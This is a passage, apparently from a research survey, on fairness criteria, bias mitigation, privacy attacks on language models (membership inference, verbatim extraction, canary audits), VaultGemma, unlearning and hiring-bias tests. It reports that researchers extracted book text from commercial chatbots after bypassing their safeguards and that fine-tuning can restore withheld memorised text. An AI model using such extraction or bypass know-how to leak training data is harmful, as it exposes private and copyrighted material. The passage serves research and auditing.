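miscalibration between groups + imbalance in scores = mean squared error × (group A's share of positives − group A's share of negatives)

The terms on the left are weighted averages, and imbalance means that people with the same outcome get different average scores in the two groups. In the example above, group A makes up 71% of the positives and 38% of the negatives, so the bracket is about 0.33 whatever model the insurer uses. Making the model more accurate reduces the total. A correction that lowers accuracy may close one gap, but it widens others by more. The total can be small even when the model is unfair, because unfairness in opposite directions cancels out.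 Elzayn and Goldin also show that the conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as the size of a loss.

Another reply is to choose the criterion according to the harm at stake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets. The consequence of a flag also matters. If COMPAS decided who received helpful services instead of who stayed in jail, a false positive would benefit the person flagged. If each flag in the insurance example causes an eleven-month wait, flags delay honest people in group A by an average of 1.65 months, compared with 0.41 months in group B.

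Critics also question the base rates, which the proofs take as given. COMPAS data records arrests, not crimes, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solve 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose half of each group offends, but the police catch every offender in group A and only 40% of those in group B. The recorded base rates will be 50% and 20%, as in the example, although both groups offend at the same rate. If the model correctly flags an offender whom the police never caught, that prediction will be recorded as a false positive. Even exactly equal measured rates would therefore be little evidence that the model is fair.

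Accurate records can also reflect injustice. If past discrimination left one group poorer, and poorer people default more often, a lender that relies on the difference perpetuates the injustice. Kusner and colleagues conclude that when group membership causes the outcome, decisions should not be based on predicting that outcome, which in their view makes the incompatibility irrelevant. A lender that followed this advice would sometimes ignore a real risk of default, and its decisions would depend on a causal model that others could dispute. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed and lets people's behaviour respond to the model.

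### How mitigation methods work

*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) uses the standard names pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing for protections in the data, the training and the output.

Reweighting is a form of pre-processing. A common version gives each example the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

In the example, 35% of all 2,000 claims are fraudulent. Group A's fraudulent claims get a weight of 0.7 and its honest ones 1.3, while group B's get 1.75 and about 0.81. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 35%, so a claimant's group no longer helps the model predict fraud. But the actual claimants still have base rates of 50% and 20%, so the incompatibility result applies in full once the model is in use. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a related warning about hiring data. Researchers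 resampled the data to equalise base rates and appeared to achieve parity on the usual measures, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

In-processing can set a hard limit on the gap in error rates between groups, such as two percentage points, instead of only penalizing the gap. One algorithm finds the group for which the current model exceeds the limit by the most and gives errors on that group more weight. A second algorithm then trains a model with the new weights, and the two steps repeat. This produces a collection of models, from which the system picks one at random for each decision.

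Hardt and colleagues show that post-processing can equalise one error rate by setting a separate threshold for each group. Equalising both the false positive and false negative rates is harder, because each threshold fixes a pair of rates and the groups may have no useful pair in common. Their solution is to use two thresholds for a group. The system flags everyone above the higher threshold, nobody below the lower one, and those in between at random with a fixed probability, so two people in the same group with identical scores can get different results.

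Under equalised odds, a model can perform no better for any group than it does for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data on that group. Until that happens, people in the other group may be worse off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which lowering the threshold for the second group raises its false positive rate to the first group's 26.9%, so the system wrongly flags more people.

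Unlike a differential privacy guarantee, equal error rates may not hold when the data distribution changes. Thresholds that equalise them on last year's claims may not do so for a new customer base.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Even when race or sex is removed from the data, other facts often reveal it. Where housing is segregated, for example, postcode is a good predictor of race, and a model can learn to use it. Facts that can stand in for a protected attribute are called proxies.

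Removing race from a model's inputs can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but do not drive more aggressively than anyone else. An insurance model based only on car colour will overcharge them. In the simple linear case, a model that also uses race can remove the overcharge by correcting for the group's preference for red cars.

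Removing every trace of the protected attribute goes too far. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that when base rates differ, features that carry no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, cannot predict the outcome at all. Developers therefore have to decide which proxies are acceptable, and accounts differ on what makes a fact a proxy. It might be a proxy because it correlates strongly with the protected attribute, because it is predictive only through that correlation, or because past discrimination explains the correlation. A postcode used in lending may not be a proxy on the second account, since it also reflects wealth, but it is one on the third.

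Statistics cannot always show whether a score is fair. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases in which group, outcome and score have exactly the same joint distribution. In one, the most accurate score profiles people by group, or by a stand-in such as the language they speak at home. In the other, the score uses only income, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between groups. An audit limited to group, outcome and score cannot distinguish the two cases.

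### Groups within groups

Fairness to each group separately does not ensure fairness to their intersections. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by sex and by race, and a model that flags all black men and all white women but nobody else. The model flags half of each sex and half of each race, so an auditor who checks sex and race separately finds equal rates, even though every black man is flagged and no black woman is. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods, including reweighting and post-processing, often satisfy fairness constraints for single attributes while violating them for intersections.

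No imperfect model can be fair to every possible subgroup, because one subgroup consists of exactly the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect a large but limited family of groups, such as all combinations of the protected attributes. Even checking a model against such a family is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning methods can often do it in practice. In one test, the researchers approximately equalised false positive rates across all groups definable by a weighted sum of 18 attributes.

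Their guarantee limits each group's gap multiplied by its share of the population. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up half the population can have a gap of two percentage points, but a group that makes up 2% can have one of fifty. The smallest minorities therefore get the weakest protection. There is a statistical reason for some leniency, because standard measures often flag violations that are essentially noise when applied to small intersectional groups, as Ferrara (2026) shows in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

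*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) offers a partial answer called multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately calibrated in every group of a large collection. The algorithm repeatedly finds a group and a score where predictions are too high or too low on average, and corrects them. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the truth, so the process ends. The paper proves that this works for any collection of sufficiently large groups, with little loss of usefulness. But multicalibration leaves error rates unequal wherever base rates differ, for the reason Kleinberg and colleagues gave.

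### Combining fair systems

Analysts can add up the privacy loss ε across computations, but fairness has no such general rule. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that systems that each satisfy individual fairness can be unfair when combined.

Their main example is online advertising. Suppose an employer bids to show a job advert to equally qualified men and women with the same probability, 50%. A grocery company bids for 60% of the women and 20% of the men, because their interest in groceries differs by that much, and it always outbids the employer. A woman then sees the job advert with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, and a man with probability 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, even though both companies bid fairly for their own purposes. Researchers have seen the same pattern in practice. An advert for science and technology careers reached more men than women, although the advertiser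 had not targeted it by sex. The researchers suspected that other advertisers had outbid this one for women's attention.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that changing the rule for resolving competing bids does not solve the problem in general. They solve it by first choosing an advertiser at random and then letting only that advertiser decide whether to bid. If each advertiser is chosen half the time, men and women both see the job advert with probability 25%. However, some advertising space stays empty even though the other advertiser would have bought it.

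Small differences can also add up across decisions. Suppose one applicant has a 10% chance at each of ten colleges and another has 15%, and individual fairness allows this five-point difference. If the colleges decide independently, the applicants' chances of getting into at least one are 65% and 80%, a gap of 15 points. The order in which candidates are considered also matters. A company that assesses each candidate fairly but hires the first suitable one favours people who hear about the job early, often through friends or family who work there. Considering candidates in random order removes that advantage, but only if the company waits until everyone has had a chance to apply.

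## Laboratory tests of privacy protections

Most language models have no ε because their developers train them without added noise. No proof limits what these models retain, so researchers attack them to find out how much they leak. Privately trained models need testing too, because a large ε guarantees very little and a software bug can void the guarantee. In some tests, researchers try to work out which records were in the training data or get the model to reproduce training text. In others, they plant marker records in the data and look for traces of them after training.

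### Detecting training records

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive in itself. If a clinic trains a model only on the records of its HIV patients, anyone who finds out that Anna's record was among them learns her diagnosis.

Training raises the probability a model gives to the texts it trains on, so in the simplest attacks, the attacker guesses that any text with a high enough probability was in the training data. But a cliché gets a high probability even if it wasn't in the training data. Stronger attacks correct for this with reference models. The attacker trains many models on similar data, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles more.

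Researchers usually report an attack's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Reference models take a lot of computing power to train, so researchers had previously used them only on a small scale. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 of them, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When each model processed every text once, with the amount of data matched to its size by a standard rule, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with a billion. The AUC reached 0.753 for one model trained on less data than the rule prescribes. Repetition also made the attack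 more successful, with the AUC rising from 0.573 to 0.797 as a model with 140 million parameters went through its data ten times.

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that the attack flagged most confidently for one model. Of these, 713 had been in the training data, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attack can therefore detect that a text was in the training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. The result for a single text was often unstable and could change if the researchers retrained the model on the same data in a different order. Someone who suspects that a company trained a model on her emails would get only weak evidence from such an attack.

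Some earlier papers reported an AUC of about 0.8 for attacks that needed much less computation, but their tests were flawed. A popular benchmark compared Wikipedia articles written before 2017, which were in the training data, with articles written after 2023, which were not. An attack could therefore score well just by detecting how old a text was. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple word-counting program that identified 94.7% of the older articles, at a false positive rate of 5%, without using the language model.

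Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing models partway through training. They compared texts that a model had already processed with texts that came later in the same shuffled order, so the two sets did not differ systematically. None of six published attacks did significantly better than chance against models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This does not show that the models were safe. The attack that Hayes and colleagues used required too much computation to include, and it can succeed where less demanding attacks fail.

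Attacks work somewhat better on larger models and other kinds of data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters, after matching the two sets of texts for wording and, where possible, date and quality. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. One of them scored 0.59 on data from the first stage of training, which is mostly web pages, code and academic papers, and 0.78 on data from the next stage, largely because curated maths problems were easy to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the texts, an attack's AUC could change by as much as 0.42, more than twice the margin by which the best attacks beat guessing.

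### Measuring memorised text

Extraction is a more direct test of memorisation, in which researchers prompt a model to reproduce its training text. They typically take a 100-token passage of this text (a token is a word or piece of a word), give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with the next 50. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences.

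In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) showed how much one can miss by relying on such averages. They tested 14 models on 200 books, starting a new passage every ten characters. They calculated the probability of each continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, instead of generating text repeatedly. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token continuation has a probability of only about 0.5%. They counted any continuation with a probability above 0.1% as extractable.

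Most models had not memorised most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. But passages that the model had at least a 1% probability of reproducing covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book, and passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. In *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, passages that met the 1% threshold covered 0.38% of the book. Cooper and colleagues also tested books published after the model's training ended. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, nothing in those books came close to counting as extractable.

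The follow-up by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, focuses on this comparison with text from outside the training data. A fluent model will sometimes continue a text correctly without having memorised it. A model with 32 billion parameters correctly produced the next 10 tokens of Wikipedia passages 7.54% of the time for training text and about 1.84% of the time for newer articles, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which means that short matches are more common but much weaker evidence of memorisation.

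The follow-up also distinguishes what a model has memorised from what anyone could extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author and concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. An attacker making a thousand attempts a second would need several times the age of the universe to extract some of the rest. The amount memorised can therefore greatly overstate the practical privacy risk from a given attack, though a better attack might extract more of the memorised text.

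A failed extraction is not evidence that the model no longer stores the text, because a different prompt might work or the test might be too strict. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives examples of passages that a model would never reproduce exactly but would reproduce with a few small changes more than 80% of the time. A test that requires an exact match counts these passages as safe, although a leaked medical letter with one changed comma still exposes the patient's private information.

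Companies try to stop their chatbots from reproducing training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book when asked to continue it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 reproduced text from it only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then reproduced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

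Bestsellers are an extreme case, because the web contains many copies of their text. A model is much less likely to reproduce an email that appears once in its training data. Still, a low average rate of reproduction doesn't guarantee that a particular document is safe, and the person it concerns usually can't find out how many copies the developer collected.

### Audits with planted records

Developers can run a better-controlled test because they decide what goes into the training data. They create marker records, known as canaries, add some to the training data and hold back others of the same kind. After training, they check whether the model gives higher probabilities to the added canaries than to those held back. If developers choose at random which canaries to add, differences in wording or date cannot explain the result.

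An audit can also check a claimed ε. Under differential privacy with δ at zero, an attack's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate. It follows that

ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

Suppose an attack recognises 40% of the planted canaries and wrongly flags 1% of those held back. Then ε must be at least ln 40, or about 3.7. If the developer had claimed an ε of 1, the attack should have recognised at most 2.7% of the planted canaries. With thousands of canaries, chance could not explain the difference, so the proof or the code must contain an error.

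A low result is harder to interpret because the canaries may have been badly chosen. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, explain that strange canaries usually leave the clearest traces, but a model may fail to learn text that is too strange, especially if developers adjust only a small share of its parameters. They had a language model write canaries that were unusual but coherent, then tested them by fine-tuning, or further training, a model with 12 billion parameters on emails from the energy company Enron.

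Mitchell and colleagues also audited synthetic data, artificial emails that an organisation might generate with the fine-tuned model and publish in place of the real ones. They trained a second model on the artificial emails and found that it favoured the planted canaries. In some cases they could reconstruct part of a canary's text. Replacing real records with artificial ones therefore does not by itself guarantee privacy.

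The most informative audits train a model many times, which takes too much computation for a large one. Planting many canaries in a single run takes less, but Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett show in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) that the canaries' effects interfere with each other, which limits how close the audit can get to the true ε. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reduces the interference by choosing canaries more carefully, but finds that one-run audits are still weaker than those with many runs. Results for canaries also may not carry over to real records. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), another canary study, warns against treating its measurements as privacy guarantees for real records.

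### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters and was the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Ignoring δ, this means that an observer who starts out 50% sure that a particular sequence was in the training data can become at most 88% sure.

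The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeated sequence separately. If someone's address appears in five sequences, the total ε can reach 10, which allows near certainty about whether the address was in the training data. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge that the model will generally be able to provide a fact that many training sequences contain. They add that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to whom.

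Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data and found no memorisation, even when it counted near-exact matches. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorised some text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi objected in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that most of these passages probably occur only once, and that models rarely memorise such passages. They tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model with a similar training recipe. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

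This result is compatible with the guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. It is also less certain than Google's result, because Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that the passages were in VaultGemma's training data and did not test comparable text from outside it. Some of the completions may have been good predictions rather than memorized text. But in one case VaultGemma correctly supplied the second half of a hash, an effectively random string of characters that it could hardly have predicted.

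The privacy protection also made the model less capable. The table compares VaultGemma with a newer ordinary model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019. The first three rows come from Google's report, and the last two from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured the percentage of each model's factual claims that were correct.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
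|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual accuracy, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

As Feldman's work on rare cases would suggest, the gap is widest in trivia, where a model needs facts that may appear in only a few documents. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole difference. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. No larger model appears to have been trained privately from scratch since.

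### Public pretraining and private fine-tuning

As a compromise, most organisations that want a private language model take an ordinary one trained on public web data and fine-tune it on their own records with differential privacy. The model has already learned grammar and general knowledge, so the noise that differential privacy adds does less damage. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented this as a practical route for companies with sensitive data, using the same software used to train VaultGemma.

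The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. A hospital can truthfully tell its patients that the model protects their records, but it can't promise the same to people whose details were on the web. Google's VaultGemma report, citing work by Tramèr and colleagues, argues that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because it may have memorised personal information before private fine-tuning began. Text on the public web may be there without the consent of the people it describes, as with leaked files, court records and addresses that someone else posted.

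The compromise is still reasonable when the fine-tuning data is much more sensitive than the web data, as it is in the hospital. Training everything privately would protect more people, but on current results it would give doctors a considerably worse model. It would make sense for anyone advertising the ε to state which data the guarantee covers.

### Whether unlearning removes anything

Benchmarks for machine unlearning usually check that a model can no longer answer questions about the removed material and can still answer others. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes several. TOFU uses facts about invented authors, so a model cannot have learned them anywhere else. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and RWKU also checks whether the model keeps general abilities such as reasoning.

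A model can pass these tests while still containing information that it no longer outputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes between suppressing outputs, weakening the information inside the model, and removing it completely, and concludes that most methods that adjust the parameters only suppress outputs. One common method reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to increase the model's error on the unwanted text. *SoK* (2025), a survey, argues that this mostly trains the model to behave as if it had forgotten the text when it encounters it.

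Researchers can test whether a model still holds information it was meant to forget by training it a little more. If it recovers the material much faster than a model that never had it, the material was probably still there. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applied several common unlearning methods to Llama 2, using the TOFU benchmark, and then fine-tuned the models on the removed facts. With three standard methods, the knowledge returned rapidly. The paper's own method resisted better but did not match retraining from scratch. In some studies, removed knowledge came back even after fine-tuning on harmless data. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning can bring back memorised text that commercial models normally withhold.

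No general figure exists for how often removed information returns. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), even the ranking of methods can change with the material to be removed, the recovery test and the way researchers combine the scores. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) criticise existing benchmarks for lacking active attempts to extract the information and for leaving out harmless questions close to the removed subject. For example, a model that has unlearned how to make a virus more dangerous should still explain how a vaccine works. Their extended version of the WMDP benchmark tests both whether the removed information can be extracted and whether the model can still answer such harmless questions.

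*SoK* accepts that suppression may be enough for some commercial products. If a company keeps the model on its own servers and controls every change to it, a user may have no practical way to recover the suppressed information. That argument fails for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. Suppression also does little for someone with a legal right to have her data erased, if the law requires actual removal. Short of retraining, *SoK* finds no theory that guarantees removal from a language model and no conclusive test for it.

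### What models infer about people

A language model can also reveal facts about people who were never in its training data. Someone who asks to move a Friday meeting because it would run past sunset may be disclosing her religion without mentioning it. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites experiments by Staab and colleagues in which language models inferred people's age, location and occupation from such indirect clues. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes how such experiments usually work. Researchers collect texts by people whose characteristics they know, ask a model to guess those characteristics, and count the correct guesses.

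An AI assistant that writes on a person's behalf may also reveal something private about them. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for this by giving a second model only the assistant's outgoing message and allowing it up to three guesses at the private fact. A guess must name the underlying fact, such as the illness or religion behind a request for a special meal, rather than just the request. An assistant may also store notes about its user outside the model, and *Hidden Risks of Jev* cites work in which researchers recovered private information from such a memory just by asking questions.

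Membership inference, extraction and canary audits cannot detect this kind of disclosure, because they test for traces of training data. Differential privacy does not prevent it either, because the model combines general patterns with whatever the person has just written. Similarly, differential privacy does not stop an insurer from applying a study's findings to a smoker who took no part. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) inferred sensitive attributes from Reddit comments with relatively simple programs, so restricting access to the most powerful systems would not protect the commenters.

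## Laboratory tests of bias mitigation

Proofs show which fairness criteria conflict, but not how well mitigation methods work on real data. To test this, researchers train models on public datasets, apply the methods and measure the gaps that remain between groups.

### Comparisons on standard datasets

Early comparisons gave unstable results. In 2019, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues compared several methods and found that the results depended on how they split each dataset into training and test data. The problem persists. In one experiment, *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) trained a single model and measured its fairness repeatedly on fresh samples of 1,000 records. The measured gaps varied widely on some datasets, partly because a single error can noticeably change the rate for a small group. If a sample contains 50 honest people from a minority, one more false positive raises that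 group's false positive rate by two percentage points.

Training also involves chance. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimates that, for one group of speech models, a difference of up to 0.30 between two models' ethnicity gaps, on a normalised scale, could come from the random seed alone. The estimate is rough because it is based on six training runs, but many published improvements are based on only one.

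By 2023, hundreds of papers claimed to improve on the method Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, checked such claims by training 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly US census data. They found two faults in earlier comparisons. Researchers had often compared a new method that left a small gap in error rates with thresholds that removed the gap completely, which reduces accuracy more. They had also started from different underlying models, so a new method could do better just because its underlying model was more accurate.

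To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt first ignored fairness and set each model's thresholds to maximize accuracy. This "unprocessing" showed how good the underlying scores were. They then took the most accurate model on each dataset and set group thresholds that allowed a gap of zero, one percentage point, two points and so on. At every size of gap, this model matched or beat all 1,000 models trained on the same census data, including those that used elaborate fairness methods. One of the better rival methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

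Theory predicts this result when a model's scores are close to the best possible, which is plausible for tables of facts such as age, education and occupation. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Discrimination law may also forbid separate thresholds, even though they perform best in laboratory tests.

Newer comparisons mostly find that other methods rarely do better than adjusting the output. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found it the most reliable approach for models trained on artificial records generated with differential privacy. When *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined it with a training-time method, the result usually fell between those of the two methods used alone. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that choosing prompts and examples to make a language model's predictions fairer worked consistently worse than conventional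 fairness methods. But *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested threshold adjustment in eight settings, including farm lending and education, and found that its effect varied by setting and by model. Five exceptional results reversed after the researchers required a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on separate data.

Bias mitigation can narrow the gap between groups without helping the disadvantaged one. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods to 44 prediction tasks and looked at each group separately. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group received the favourable outcome much more often in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while the advantaged group received it much less often in 31.3% to 62.5%. Earlier studies of images and text had found that methods closed the gap by lowering performance for everybody.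 Chen and colleagues then tried applying the best method only to the disadvantaged group. Its members gained and the other group lost nothing, but this produced about one more favourable decision per hundred people than applying the method to everyone. A lender might accept the additional approvals, but an employer with a fixed number of vacancies could not make additional hires.

Three of the five datasets in that study were Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, which *BiMi Sheets* (2025), citing other researchers, considers unsuitable for comparing mitigation methods. Results on them also depend heavily on choices unrelated to mitigation. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports figures at two thresholds for an ordinary model on Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Raising the threshold from 0.22 to 0.5 cut the gap in selection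 rates from 40 to 24 percentage points but widened the gap in error rates from 28 to 39 points, so a developer could present either threshold as the fairer one.

### Fairness at another hospital

Testing a model on a held-back part of the same dataset cannot show whether it will stay fair elsewhere. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from Stanford, Bethesda, Spain and Vietnam. They focused on underdiagnosis, or how often a model misses disease in people who have it.

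On the Boston data, ordinary models had underdiagnosis gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Yang and colleagues suspected that the models used demographic shortcuts, relying on the clues to age, sex and race that an X-ray contains. If most young patients in the training data are healthy, for example, a model that treats signs of youth as signs of health will often be right, but it will miss disease in the young. To test this, they froze each model's internal features and trained a simple program to predict the patient's group from them. The better this program did, the larger the fairness gap tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the task of recognising X-rays without disease. This fits the shortcut explanation but does not prove it, since a model can encode a patient's age without using it.

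Mitigation worked well in Boston. Some methods gave more weight to small groups. Others trained the model against a second model that predicted the patient's group from the first model's features, which pushed the first model to remove information about the group. The best models largely closed a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest patients in detecting an enlarged heart, with about the same overall performance. In recognising X-rays without disease, however, models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, as the incompatibility proofs would suggest.

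Much of this fairness did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues checked whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere, for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and weak in three more. Diagnostic performance carried over well in every case.

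A simple identity shows where the fairness went:

gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + rise in women's error rate − rise in men's error rate

A model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays without disease wrongly declared almost the same share of ill women and ill men healthy there, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston data, that share rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Equalising the rates at Stanford could not have prevented this, because the move to Boston data increased the error rate more for women. This arithmetic does not explain why, but the two collections are very different. About 10% of the Stanford images showed no disease, compared with 40% of those from Boston.

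A hospital that must choose a model before seeing data from its own patients can still improve its chances of getting a fair one. In 42 tests on outside data, choosing the model whose features revealed least about patients' groups gave smaller fairness gaps on average than choosing the model that had been fairest in Boston. This approach doesn't suit every case, because some characteristics are medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

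Researchers have also tried adding synthetic X-rays to the training data, as in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025). *From Fragile to Certified* instead calculates the worst fairness gap on any data within a set distance of the test data. A hospital can use this as a cautious figure only if it can guess how far its own patients are from those in the test data. Another option is to keep measuring after the model goes into use. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tried a method that adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level, but tested it only on a simulated shift.

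### Paired tests of language models

Researchers test language models for bias with a method borrowed from studies of human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. To test a language model, researchers give it two applications that are identical except for the name or another signal, such as a graduation date. Any systematic difference in the model's answers must then come from that signal.

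This test works only if the two résumés are equivalent apart from the signal. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that a language model asked to write both versions may also change how qualified the candidate seems, so they generate a neutral résumé first and add the signal in a separate step.

Paired tests can establish cause and effect inside the model, but they do not show what happens after it makes a recommendation. A recruiter may follow the recommendation, ignore it or overcorrect for a bias she has read about. Officials using a similar system may check only the cases it flags, and applicants who learn about the screening may rewrite their résumés. Researchers therefore cannot calculate the number of lost jobs from a gap of two percentage points in recommendations.

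The direction of the bias appears to have changed since 2023. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of résumés for real US job postings. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, recommended only the candidate with a typically white name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A large experiment with human recruiters found a gap of 1.6 points. The other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, had either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to reduce bias caused the reversal, but they did not test this, and results from one 2023 model are weak evidence of how others from that year behaved.

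*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined the effect of such training more directly by comparing ten open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. The post-trained versions were better at choosing well-matched candidates but 3.6% less likely to pick older applicants. They also agreed with each other more, and the share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among the post-trained models, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's age, race and gender. An applicant whom one biased recruiter turns down can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if other employers use models with the same bias. Tests of one model at a time would miss these shared rejections, and tests of race and gender only would miss the effect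 on older applicants.

### What realistic detail changes

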